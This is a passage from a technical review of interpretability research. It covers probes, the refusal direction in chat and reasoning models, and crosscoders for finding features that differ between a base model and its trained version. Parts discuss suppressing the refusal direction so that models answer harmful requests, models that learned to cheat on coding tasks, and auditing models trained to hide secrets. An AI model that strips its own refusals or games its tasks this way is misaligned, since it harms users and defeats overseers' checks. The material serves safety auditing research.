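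They take this as evidence that the models use what the probes read. The evidence doesn't show this, because the models could make their comparisons from other information that happens to agree with the probes. A better test would be to change the activations along the probe's direction and see whether the comparisons change. Tsatsos didn't run such a test either, so we don't know whether the safety direction affects how the distilled models respond.

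*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) found that the truthfulness direction was very similar in base and post-trained models, and that the base model's direction could be used to intervene on the post-trained one. The refusal direction transferred less well.

### Probes for deception and goals

These results are encouraging for probes that read properties of a prompt, such as its topic or how harmful it is. A model needs to represent such properties to predict text, so further training is unlikely to remove them. Auditors also want to detect deception and hidden goals, which are properties of the model's own conduct. Reinforcement learning can change these directly, and the base model may have no consistent representation of them for a probe to learn from.

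The limited evidence on deception is less encouraging. Bottman and Oblomkov cite work by Taufeeque and colleagues on models that learned through RLVR to cheat on programming tasks. A probe for that kind of cheating, retrained on the final model, could still separate cheating code from honest code. Probes for deception in general did much worse, even after retraining, so there is little reason to expect deception probes trained only on the base model to work on the final one.

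None of these studies tested a probe for a model's goals. Most of their activations came from prompts or short sentences, before the model had written any reasoning. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and a probe that works at the end of the prompt could fail partway through them.

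## Whether the refusal direction survives reasoning training

Most of the probe studies only read activations. Researchers who study refusal have also changed activations and observed how the model responded, so they have evidence about whether the model uses the information as well as whether a probe can read it. They have linked refusal to a single direction in chat models, found signs of that direction in base models, and looked for a similar one in reasoning models.

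### What the direction represents

Arditi and colleagues computed the refusal direction by subtracting a chat model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones, much as Tsatsos did for the safety direction. This difference in means shows only that the model distinguishes the two kinds of request, which it could do without ever refusing one. Interventions link the direction to refusal. In 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, suppressing the direction made the models far less likely to refuse harmful requests, with little effect on their other abilities, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones.

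The name "refusal direction" may be misleading. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the direction might represent something like "harm" or "danger", and that refusal follows from it. If so, the direction could survive further training even if the model no longer refused.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on this in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. They compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals of questions the model couldn't answer, such as questions about fictional people. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts, pairing each prompt the model should refuse with a similar one it should answer. They computed a direction for each kind of refusal in three instruction-tuned models and in a version of each with extra refusal training.

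At the layer where the directions for safety refusals and knowledge refusals agreed best, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79. A question about someone who doesn't exist isn't especially dangerous, so the shared part is probably not just a representation of danger. But a probe trained on knowledge refusals was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, while one trained on safety refusals was 80% to 86% accurate on knowledge refusals. The refusal direction may therefore combine a general signal for declining with information about harm.

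### Refusal before safety training

Recognising a harmful request would help a base model predict text, because people reply to such requests differently. To look for this ability, Arditi and colleagues took the refusal direction from chat models and measured how strongly the activations of four base models pointed along it. The base models expressed the direction much as the chat models did, which is good evidence that it exists before safety training. But Arditi and colleagues didn't intervene on the base models, so they didn't show that the direction makes a base model refuse.

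*Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane et al., 2024) measured how often base models refuse requests presented as a conversation between a user and an assistant. The base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and 3% of the harmless ones, compared with 90% and 3% for chat models. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, applying a vector from the chat model's activations to the base model could both induce and prevent refusals.

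The vector came from the chat model, but the base model already responded to it. So in these two models, chat training seems to have strengthened an existing mechanism instead of building a new one.

It is less clear that the mechanism came from ordinary human writing. The pretraining data for Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 may have included ChatGPT answers, including refusals, and their developers disclose little about the data. LLaMA 1 7B's training text can't include any, because it predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The evidence from that model didn't fit the pattern of simple reinforcement.

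Pythia 12B's training data, the Pile, also predates ChatGPT. According to a reply to the post, the model refused 13% of harmful requests. It refused all of them when the prompt began by describing a helpful AI assistant, though some of these refusals were incompetent and the model often wrote nonsense. So a base model can refuse without having seen ChatGPT's refusals, but the mechanism in Gemma and Qwen may still come partly from training on them.

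### Where in the reasoning refusal takes shape

A chat model begins its answer immediately, so its first few words usually show whether it will refuse. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought first, and any part of it could affect whether the model refuses.

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2026) covers three distilled models and GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. GPT-OSS-20B is the only one of the four that went through reinforcement learning itself. OpenAI also trained it to reason about written safety rules, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning.

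The researchers used 2,446 harmful or borderline prompts. For each prompt, they generated five chains of thought and five answers from each chain. They scored each answer from 0, for a refusal, to 1, for a specific and convincing harmful answer. If the chain of thought affects the outcome, answers from the same chain should agree more than answers from different chains. The table gives the average standard deviation of the scores.

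| Model | All answers to a prompt | Answers from one chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Some of this drop would occur even if the reasoning had no effect. Suppose a model answers a prompt fully 24 times and happens to refuse once. The standard deviation over all 25 answers is 0.20. It is 0.40 within the chain that led to the refusal and 0 within each of the other four chains, so the average within-chain standard deviation is 0.08.

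The drop for GPT-OSS-20B, to a fifteenth of the original value, is too large for this to explain. The distilled models' averages are less conclusive, but individual prompts provide stronger evidence for at least one of them. For one prompt, the researchers generated ten answers from each of five chains in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Two chains always led to full compliance, and the other three always led to refusal.

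To find which part of the chain mattered, Yamaguchi and colleagues chose 32 prompts per model, for two models, on which different chains led to opposite outcomes. They kept the first sentence of a chain and had the model write the rest ten times, then did the same with the first two sentences, and so on. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the first sentence often determined the outcome. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome became predictable more gradually.

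The distilled model was very sensitive to small differences in wording. For one harmful request, two opening sentences with almost the same meaning led to average scores of 0.98 and 0 over 15 completions each. The same openings had broadly similar effects in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which started from a different base model but learned from the same DeepSeek-R1 samples. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that both models learned the association from DeepSeek-R1, although they didn't test DeepSeek-R1 itself.

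They also suggest that distillation may teach a model to write text that looks like deliberation without teaching it to deliberate. If so, results from distilled models may not apply well to models trained by reinforcement learning. That is plausible, but GPT-OSS-20B is also larger than the distilled models and had much more safety training, and either difference could explain why its outcomes took longer to settle. The 32 prompts are unusual by design, so they don't show when the model settles on refusing a request that it always refuses.

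### Whether the direction still controls refusal

Yamaguchi and colleagues then repeated the causal test used on the chat models. They computed their directions by comparing cases that a model consistently refused with cases it consistently answered, whereas the chat-model test compared harmful requests with harmless ones. They made one version from activations at the end of the prompt and another from activations during the chain of thought.

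Suppressing either version of the refusal direction made all four models more likely to comply. The models normally refused 30% to 93% of 487 test prompts, and suppression reduced this to about 10% or less. The effect was less consistent on 24 prompts that all four models normally refused, where the average compliance score rose to between 0.29 and 0.89, depending on the model and the version of the direction. For GPT-OSS-20B, it was 0.52 with one version and 0.56 with the other, well short of full compliance.

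Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that the refusal direction controls refusal less reliably in reasoning models than in chat models. However, they compare their results with those of Arditi and colleagues, who used different models and prompts. Running the same test on matched chat and reasoning models would give a fairer comparison.

The intervention also affected ordinary reasoning. The researchers tested the four models on competition mathematics, expert-level science questions and a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Scores fell in ten of the twelve comparisons, typically by 5% to 30% of the original score, so a model that had scored 50% would drop to between 35% and 47.5%.

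They take this as a sign that refusal is harder to separate from general abilities in reasoning models. Longer answers could also explain some of the loss, because small errors accumulate, so the same intervention could reduce accuracy more in a reasoning model than in a chat model. If an intervention lowers the chance of getting each step right from 99% to 98.5%, accuracy falls by about two points on a five-step answer but about 14 on a 50-step solution. Suppressing an unrelated direction of similar strength would show how much of the loss is specific to refusal.

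The two versions of the direction generally had low cosine similarity, which Yamaguchi and colleagues interpret as evidence that several directions contribute to refusal. They may be right, but the versions also come from different kinds of text. A chain of thought that leads to refusal often discusses rules and harm, while one that leads to an answer discusses the task, so the second version could partly represent what the model has just written.

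### How the training method affects refusal

These four models differ in too many ways for a comparison to show how a particular kind of training changes refusal. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) instead trains the same models in three ways: ordinary SFT on safe answers, SFT on answers that begin with GPT-4o-written reasoning about whether the request is harmful, and ORPO, a form of preference tuning.

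They applied each method to Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. They describe all three as base models, but they also call Qwen3-8B a reasoning model and switch its thinking mode on and off, so they probably used the released, post-trained version. The training data differed somewhat between methods, with 20,000 prompts for the two kinds of SFT and 11,179 for ORPO.

In all three models, each method changed the refusal direction, and each produced a different one. The directions after ordinary SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction after SFT with reasoning. In Gemma's later layers, the cosine similarity between the ordinary SFT and ORPO directions fell from 0.80 to 0.72. When Nguyen and colleagues recomputed the directions from random samples of the prompts, the results usually had a cosine similarity above 0.9, so sampling error is unlikely to explain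 all of the change.

Reasoning examples also changed where the direction was strongest. In Llama and Qwen, the direction peaked in the later-middle layers after ordinary SFT or ORPO, but grew gradually through the network after SFT with reasoning. To find which parts of each network affected refusal, the researchers swapped activations between runs on harmful and harmless prompts. In Llama, the most influential part was an attention head after ordinary SFT and an MLP after SFT with reasoning. In Qwen, MLPs had the most influence with every training method they used, so the change in Llama may not be general.

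Nguyen and colleagues found that exchanging activations in the first layer affected refusal in nearly every trained model. They take this as evidence that the models inherited concepts of harm from pretraining. The evidence is weak because replacing activations that early is close to replacing the prompt.

They also strengthened the refusal direction to see whether the models would better resist 250 adversarial prompts. The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers, along with their accuracy on 200 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. These results are for the strongest setting, at the layers where the direction was most prominent.

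| Model and training | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, ordinary SFT | 43.2% | 35.2% | 52.5% | 53.0% |
| Gemma, SFT with reasoning | 36.0% | 17.2% | 43.0% | 42.5% |
| Qwen, ordinary SFT | 32.8% | 5.6% | 59.0% | 30.0% |
| Qwen, SFT with reasoning | 32.4% | 30.8% | 64.5% | 59.0% |

In Gemma, strengthening the refusal direction had a larger effect after SFT with reasoning than after ordinary SFT. In Qwen, it had a large effect after ordinary SFT and almost none after SFT with reasoning, though the large effect came with a severe loss of knowledge. These are single runs, but the differences are too large to be only sampling noise. So training on reasoning increased the direction's effect in Gemma and reduced it in Qwen.

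The study doesn't cover reinforcement learning. Nguyen and colleagues left out methods that generate new data during training, because each model would then have learned from different examples. Their SFT with reasoning resembles a small distillation run on safety data, and we can infer little from it about models that learn to reason by being rewarded for correct mathematics.

### Existence, alignment and control

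The claim that the refusal direction survives reasoning training could mean that the model still has a refusal direction, that the direction points the same way as before, or that it still controls refusal. The evidence for each is quite different.

| Claim | Chat models | Distilled reasoning models | Reasoning models trained by RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refusal direction exists | Yes | Yes, in three models | Yes, in GPT-OSS-20B |
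| It points the same way as in the base model | Partly | Roughly, for the safety direction; untested for refusal itself | Untested, except for a safety probe on lightly trained models |
| It controls refusal | Yes, in 13 models | Yes, but apparently less reliably | Yes, in GPT-OSS-20B, but apparently less reliably |

The evidence is weakest on whether the direction stays aligned with the original after reasoning training. For distilled models, it comes from Tsatsos, who found that the safety direction had turned by 30 to 35 degrees. Yamaguchi and colleagues computed a new direction in each reasoning model and never compared it with one from the base model. Their interventions therefore show that reasoning models have a direction that affects refusal, but not that it came from the base model.

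None of these studies follows one direction from a base model through SFT and reinforcement learning. The Olmo 3 checkpoints would be good for this. A researcher could compute the direction in the base model, then check at every later checkpoint whether it still separates harmful from harmless requests and measure the angle between it and a newly computed direction. The researcher could also test whether the base model's direction still controls refusal by strengthening it in the later model and seeing whether that model starts to refuse harmless requests, which wouldn't weaken any safeguards.

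If the base model's refusal direction still causes refusals after reinforcement learning, the later model has kept at least part of the old mechanism. If only a direction recomputed from the later model causes them, training has moved the mechanism or built another. If neither direction does, refusal might depend mainly on the reasoning the model writes. A researcher could check this by giving two checkpoints the same chain of thought and comparing how often each refuses.

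## How crosscoders find features that two models do not share

A researcher who uses a probe or a refusal direction has to decide in advance what to look for, and so may miss something new that reinforcement learning has produced. Crosscoders instead break both models' activations into thousands of features without any labels. The researcher then works out what each feature represents and whether both models have it.

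### Why one dictionary for two models

Individual coordinates of the residual stream rarely have a clear meaning. According to the superposition hypothesis, this is because a model represents far more features than it has coordinates, which works as long as only a few features are active at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to recover these features by learning a dictionary of directions, often tens of thousands, and describing each activation as a sum of a few of them. For example, it might describe the activation at "Lyon" in a wrong answer as a mixture of "French city", "answer to a geography question" and "factual error".

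If a researcher trains one SAE on each model and compares the two dictionaries, a feature might be missing from one dictionary even though both models have it, because SAE training depends partly on chance. Applying the base model's SAE to the later model avoids this problem, but that dictionary may have no entry for a feature that the base model lacked.

In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) instead trained a single dictionary, which they called a crosscoder, on both models at once.

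### From paired activations to a list of new features

As with CKA, the researcher starts from both models' residual streams on the same text. At a chosen layer, each token gives a pair of vectors, h(base) and h(later). The crosscoder uses both vectors to compute one activation for each feature j:

fⱼ = ReLU(eⱼ(base) · h(base) + eⱼ(later) · h(later) + bⱼ)

The vectors eⱼ and the offset bⱼ are learned, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The crosscoder then uses the same feature activations to reconstruct both vectors, but with a separate set of directions, called a decoder, for each model:

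ĥ(base) = sum over j of fⱼ × dⱼ(base) + c(base)

ĥ(later) = sum over j of fⱼ × dⱼ(later) + c(later)

Here the c terms are learned constants. Training minimises the reconstruction errors plus a penalty for using features:

loss = ‖h(base) − ĥ(base)‖² + ‖h(later) − ĥ(later)‖² + λ × sum over j of fⱼ × (‖dⱼ(base)‖ + ‖dⱼ(later)‖)

The last term, an L1 penalty with strength λ, keeps most features off at any given token. It adds the lengths (norms) of the two decoder vectors, x + y, so the pressure on each vector stays constant as it shrinks and can push a vector that one model doesn't need all the way to zero. If the penalty used the length of the two vectors joined together, √(x² + y²), the pressure on a short vector would fade as it shrank.

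The relative decoder norm compares the two lengths:

R = ½ × (1 + (‖d(later)‖ − ‖d(base)‖) / (the larger of the two))

R is 0 if only the base model uses the feature, 0.5 if both models use it equally and 1 if only the later model does. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) counts features with R below 0.1 as base-only, from 0.4 to 0.6 as shared and above 0.9 as new.

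Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The relative norms of the decoder vectors formed three clear clusters, and each model had between four and five thousand exclusive features. Most of these had no obvious meaning. The two decoder vectors of a shared feature nearly always pointed in the same direction, but for a few thousand features they were unrelated or opposed. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that in these cases Claude 3 Sonnet uses a concept from the base model in a new way.

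### A worked example

Suppose a crosscoder has three features that don't interfere with one another. Each has an activation of 1 whenever it appears, and λ is 0.6. If a feature's true strength in one model is s, the best decoder length a minimises

(s − a)² + 0.6a

The solution is a = s − 0.3, or zero if s is below 0.3. The penalty therefore shortens every decoder vector by 0.3.

| Feature | True strength, base | True strength, later | Fitted length, base | Fitted length, later | R | Class |
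|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text is in French | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.56 | Shared |
| Forum signature | 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | Base-only |
| Last step was wrong | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 | New |

The first two classifications are correct, but the third is not, because the base model does represent that the last step was wrong, at a quarter of the later model's strength. With the true strengths, R would be 0.875, just below the cut-off for new features. A researcher who trusted the crosscoder would conclude that training had created the feature when it had only strengthened an existing one.

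### Two artefacts

Minder and colleagues call this error "complete shrinkage". The feature's contribution to the base model remains in the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct.

In a second error, called latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits one shared feature into two copies, one only in the base model and one only in the fine-tuned model. The L1 penalty doesn't discourage this. Suppose a feature has an activation of 2 and a decoder length of 1 in each model. As one shared feature, its penalty is 2 × (1 + 1) = 4, in units of λ. As two separate features, the total penalty is 2 × (1 + 0) + 2 × (0 + 1) = 4. The reconstructions are also identical, so the training loss doesn't favor the correct description.

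A crosscoder can even save dictionary space by splitting a shared concept into two features, one exclusive to each model. If the models use the concept on overlapping but different sets of tokens, an accurate description needs three features, one for the overlap and one for each model's separate uses. The two exclusive features give the same loss.

To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues developed a check called latent scaling. For each supposedly new feature, they take its direction in the later model and find the multiple β that best fits some target y across many tokens:

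β = the value that minimises the sum over tokens of ‖β × f × d(later) − y‖²

To test for shrinkage, Minder and colleagues set y to the part of a model's activation left unexplained when the crosscoder leaves out the feature being tested. They compute β for both models and divide the base model's value by the later model's. A new feature should give a ratio near 0, and they require it to be below 0.2. In the worked example, the "last step was wrong" feature has a β of 0.25/0.7 in the base model and 1.0/0.7 in the later one. The ratio is 0.25, so this feature fails the test.

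The test for decoupling sets y to each model's reconstruction. A high ratio, here one above 0.5, means that other features rebuild the same direction in the base model.

### The BatchTopK remedy

Minder and colleagues also replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which sets a budget for the number of active features. For a batch of n tokens, the crosscoder ranks every feature activation by

fⱼ × (‖dⱼ(base)‖ + ‖dⱼ(later)‖)

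and keeps only the n × k largest. Nothing now pushes short decoder vectors towards zero. Splitting a shared feature also has a cost, because two active features use up twice as much of the budget as one.

The comparison of the two kinds of crosscoder used the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Each crosscoder had 73,728 features, with about 100 active per token.

| | L1 penalty | BatchTopK |
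|---|---|---|
| Base-only features | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared features | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only features | 3,176 | 134 |
| Chat-only features that pass latent scaling | A minority | Most |

So most of the 3,176 features that the first crosscoder classified as new were not specific to the chat model, while most of the 134 from the second, BatchTopK, were. BatchTopK also did better when the lists were the same length. Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 features with the highest relative norm from each crosscoder, and more of the BatchTopK features passed at every threshold they tried. They found the same pattern in the two Llama 3 models they tested.

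They then tested whether these features affect what the chat model writes. They added selected features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured the KL divergence from the chat model's normal predictions. Over the first few tokens of a response, adding the half of the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest relative norms closed 50% of the gap between the models, while adding the other half closed only 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, a feature's relative norm was not a useful predictor of its effect.

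Many of the BatchTopK features had clear meanings, such as a user stating something false or asking the model about its feelings. But 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on template tokens, the special markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. A base model has little reason to represent these markers as a chat model does, so some of the chat-only features may reflect an unfamiliar format. *Open source replication of Anthropic's crosscoder paper* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) used plain "User" and "Assistant" labels instead of the official template, which often broke the base model. Reasoning models have a similar problem if their training introduced special tags around the chain of thought.

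### Reserving features for each model

BatchTopK still favours shared features. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model and an exclusive one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model. The shared feature is favoured because it reduces the total error by 1.2 rather than 1.0, even though the researcher wants to find the exclusive one.

In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues examined crosscoders trained on small versions of Claude 3 Sonnet. The exclusive features that remained despite this competition were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated things. They reproduced the pattern with artificial data, but only when the dictionary had little spare capacity. Their explanation is that an exclusive feature has to combine several concepts to be useful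 enough to take up space in the dictionary. They reduced the problem by designating about 10,000 of the 250,000 features as shared and applying a much lower penalty to them, which left the other features freer to describe differences.

The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder goes further by fixing in advance which features belong to which model. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, divide the dictionary into features for model A, features for model B and shared features. The crosscoder reconstructs A's activations from A's own features and the shared ones, and does the same for B:

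loss = ‖h(A) − ĥ(A-only and shared features)‖² + ‖h(B) − ĥ(B-only and shared features)‖²

(A small extra term revives features that have stopped activating.) Since A's features aren't used to reconstruct B, they don't have to compete by being useful to both models.

To test this, Jiralerspong and Bricken created artificial activations from 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model. The new design found more of these 102 than either an ordinary crosscoder or the version with designated shared features, especially when the dictionary was small, but it also usually produced more false positives. They argue that an auditor should accept the extra false positives, since it is easier to discard one than to notice a missing feature.

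They then compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, reserving 5% of the dictionary for each model. They had no ground truth for which features were exclusive to one model, so they devised an exclusivity score. They fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate a feature's direction, and steered both models. A language model then judged how similar the effects were. Features from the reserved sections mostly received the highest exclusivity score, while those from an ordinary crosscoder were more often easy to transfer. But they scored only features that were interpretable and had a clear steering effect, so the result doesn't show how much of the reserved space was useful. They also say that most of the exclusive features did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour.

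The method found a Qwen feature that controlled how closely answers followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Steering along this feature had almost no effect on Llama. In a second comparison, the method found a feature in GPT-OSS-20B that controlled refusals to reproduce copyrighted text, a difference that Jiralerspong and Bricken hadn't known to look for.

Two problems call for caution when applying this design to a base model and its reasoning version. First, the researcher sets the reserved features' decoder length to zero in the other model, so the relative norm is no longer evidence that a feature is new. Second, Jiralerspong and Bricken report that the method can work poorly on a model and its fine-tuned version. In preliminary experiments they found "mirror features", a problem they connect to earlier work by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, who had observed nearly equal numbers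 of exclusive features in the two models, active in similar contexts. This would be surprising if each feature were unique to its model.

### Finding small changes

Fine-tuning on a narrow topic may change activations so little that a crosscoder can reconstruct them well without describing the change at all. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term to the loss that concerns only the difference between the models:

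loss(Δ) = ‖(h(later) − h(base)) − sum over non-shared j of fⱼ × (dⱼ(later) − dⱼ(base))‖²

They designate 20% of the dictionary as shared and leave those features out of this sum, so only the other 80% can account for the difference. They also train on text likely to bring out the difference. They have each model answer 100,000 general prompts, then run both models on all the answers.

The researchers tested the method on ten models that others had fine-tuned to have a known peculiarity, such as believing a false fact, hiding a secret word or giving reckless financial advice. The starting models were mostly instruction-tuned, not base models. For each model, they took the three non-shared features with the highest relative norms and steered the model along them. They counted a success if a feature changed the relevant behaviour and the texts that activated it most strongly were on topic.

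The Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten. The version with designated shared features succeeded on six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four (for one of these crosscoders, the paper lists five successes but counts four). The failures are misses, although Kassem and colleagues call them false positives. The method does produce false positives in the usual sense, because in most cases only the top feature of the three had a consistent effect.

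As a control, researchers trained a Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of one model. Every non-shared feature had a relative norm between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method didn't produce a false difference. But this test was easy because the copies' activations were identical on every token. Using two models that differ only by small random weight changes would be a harder test.

Steering the starting models along the same directions often produced the new behaviour too. For the models trained on bad advice, Kassem and colleagues take this to mean that the capability was already present but normally inactive. If so, training reweighted existing structure, and a high relative norm isn't enough to show that training created new structure.

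### A comparison without a dictionary

Kassem and colleagues also compared their method with the Activation Difference Lens, which some of the BatchTopK researchers developed. The lens works directly from the difference between the two models' activations, without a dictionary. It translates that difference into words, and an AI agent questions the model over several rounds to work out what the fine-tuning was for.

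For the Delta-Crosscoder, a language model guessed the purpose of the fine-tuning from the five texts that activated a feature most strongly and from two steered responses. Each guess was scored from 1 to 5 using a rubric. The Delta-Crosscoder and the Activation Difference Lens scored about the same on models with false beliefs and on models trained to give harmful advice, and both had perfect scores on the secret word. The Activation Difference Lens did better on a model that had learned to like cats from training on number sequences.

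The comparison is loose because Kassem and colleagues took the rival method's best scores from its own paper, where the agent could ask follow-up questions, instead of running the method themselves. Still, a method that needs no dictionary did at least as well on these narrow changes, so the benefit of a crosscoder must come from other cases. It may help more when training has changed many things at once, since a single difference vector would mix them together.

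### What crosscoders can miss

The features a crosscoder finds depend partly on its random starting point. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained their Llama and Qwen crosscoder with three seeds. The broad feature for Communist Party positions appeared in all three runs, but a Llama feature for American exceptionalism appeared in only two, as did narrower features on topics such as Taiwan. If a feature has a two-thirds chance of appearing in each run, a researcher who trains one crosscoder has a 1 in 3 chance of missing it, and one who trains three independently has a 1 in 27 chance.

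The reconstruction is also incomplete. Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK crosscoder explained about 88% of the variance in activations, and the unexplained part affects the chat model's predictions. They took the base model's reconstruction, added only the part of the chat model's activation that the crosscoder had failed to explain, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Over full responses, this brought the predictions slightly closer to the chat model's than adding all of the features did, but over the first few tokens it did much worse. The crosscoder therefore captured the chat model's behavior better at the start of an answer than later on, which is worrying for reasoning models that write thousands of tokens.

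A crosscoder is especially likely to miss rare features, because leaving them out adds little to the reconstruction error. CKA also gives rare features little weight, so a high CKA score and a crosscoder that finds no new features are not independent evidence that nothing changed.

The training text also limits which features a crosscoder can find. Minder and colleagues and Jiralerspong and Bricken all used web pages and ordinary chat conversations, which contain few long chains of thought. Jiralerspong and Bricken's second comparison included a distilled reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, but the features they highlight concern politics, copyright and a model's identity. A feature that is active only when a model abandons a failed approach would rarely have been active on this data, so crosscoders meant for reasoning models need to be trained on reasoning text.

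Crosscoders have the most trouble detecting a change in when a model uses a feature it already had. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a newly learned feature from an old one that has become active in different contexts. In their L1 crosscoder, they found 109 pairs of base-only and chat-only features whose directions were almost the same, and about 60% of these pairs were active mainly in different contexts. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues saw the same effect in artificial data, where a feature that the two models rarely used at the same time showed up as exclusive to each.

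A crosscoder can also miss a real difference between the models. If both models have the same feature on the same tokens but only the reasoning model's later layers use it, a crosscoder trained on an earlier layer would correctly identify one shared feature but miss the change in how it is used. Constructive model diffing can test for this kind of change by steering the base model to try to reproduce the reasoning model's behaviour.

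## What feature comparisons find in reasoning models

Researchers looking for new features in reasoning models have worked mainly with the models that DeepSeek distilled from R1. Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, trained crosscoders on Qwen models and their distilled versions. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, did the same for a Llama model. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, trained an ordinary SAE on the distilled Llama model and looked for the SAE's features in the base model. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, broke down the change in the MLPs instead of in the activations.

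| Study | Models | Training text | Features | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baek and Tegmark | Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters and their distilled versions | 200 million tokens of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, 200 million of general text | 32,768 | Middle of the network |
| Troitskii and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B and its distilled version | Not specified | 32,768 | Layer 15 |
| Galichin and colleagues | Distilled Llama-3.1-8B | 1 billion tokens, half chat and half reasoning | 65,536 | Layer 19 |
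| Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its distilled version | About 380 million tokens of QwQ-32B's reasoning | 8,192 per layer | All 28 layers |

All four studies found features connected with words such as "wait", which distilled models write when they hesitate or change course. There is fairly good evidence that these features affect what the distilled model writes, but much weaker evidence that the base model lacks them.

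### Features for hesitating, checking and concluding

Baek and Tegmark ranked features by a slightly different version of the relative decoder norm:

N = ‖d(later)‖ / (‖d(base)‖ + ‖d(later)‖)

Most features had an N near 0.5, the value for equal use, and the number of features fell exponentially towards both ends of the range. There was no natural boundary between shared and new features, unlike in Claude 3 Sonnet, where Lindsey and colleagues had seen three separate clusters.

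Some of the hundred features with the highest N were active when the model doubted a step or checked a calculation. To test whether such features affect the model's output, Baek and Tegmark collected places where the text continued with words such as "Wait", "Therefore" or "Alternatively", then switched off the features with N above 0.5 that were most often active on those words. The distilled model's score for the word dropped considerably, while the base model's hardly changed.

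This difference comes partly from the test itself. Switching off a feature subtracts its decoder vector from each model's activation, and the test used only features whose vector is longer in the distilled model. For a feature with N = 0.8, the vector subtracted from the distilled model is four times as long as the one subtracted from the base model. Subtracting vectors of equal length would be a fairer comparison.

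Troitskii and colleagues concentrated on the moment just before the model writes "wait". They defined each feature's contribution as

contribution = P("wait") − P("wait" with the feature switched off)

and estimated it from gradients, because running the model again for each of 32,768 features would take too long. After averaging over 620 stretches of reasoning, they kept the 50 features that raised the probability most and the 50 that lowered it most.

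The features that raised the probability of "wait" were mostly active on "wait" and "but". Steering the model towards them often made it write "wait" over and over, and steering away from them removed the word. The features that lowered the probability were more varied. Some were active as the model finished its reasoning, and steering towards others made it return to its first approach or insist that it didn't know. This second group also contained more features that the crosscoder classified as exclusive to the distilled model, though Troitskii and colleagues warn that this classification is unreliable.

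The steering was very strong, with an added vector 1.5 times as long as the activation at the highest setting, yet Troitskii and colleagues don't report a comparison with random directions. They steered all 100 features on only one problem, but tested four of them on 100 problems from MATH500, steering only the first 100 tokens of each solution. The median solution became 21% to 45% longer. Accuracy was 79% to 84% with three of the features and 61% with the fourth, compared with 81% without steering. The model could still solve most of the problems, but the extra reasoning didn't help.

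Galichin and colleagues chose ten words that DeepSeek-R1 uses much more often than written solutions do, and scored each feature by how much more active it was around those words than elsewhere. They inspected the 200 highest-scoring features by hand and kept 46 that seemed to track uncertainty, exploration or reflection. Amplifying one of these raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 53.3% to 66.7%, and amplifying another raised it on MATH500 from 93.2% to 95.4%.

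These gains are less impressive than they look. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the larger gain amounts to four of them. Galichin and colleagues also chose most of the tested features because they had done best in an earlier run on MATH500, which probably inflates the MATH500 results. The effect on length was more consistent, with one feature making the reasoning 14% to 21% longer on all three benchmarks.

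### Whether the base model lacks these features

To find out when the features appeared, Galichin and colleagues trained an SAE on activations from Llama-3.1-8B on general web text. They then continued training it in two steps, changing either the text or the model at each step. They counted a feature as present if one of the SAE's directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it.

| Model | Text | Present, of the top 200 | Present, of the 46 |
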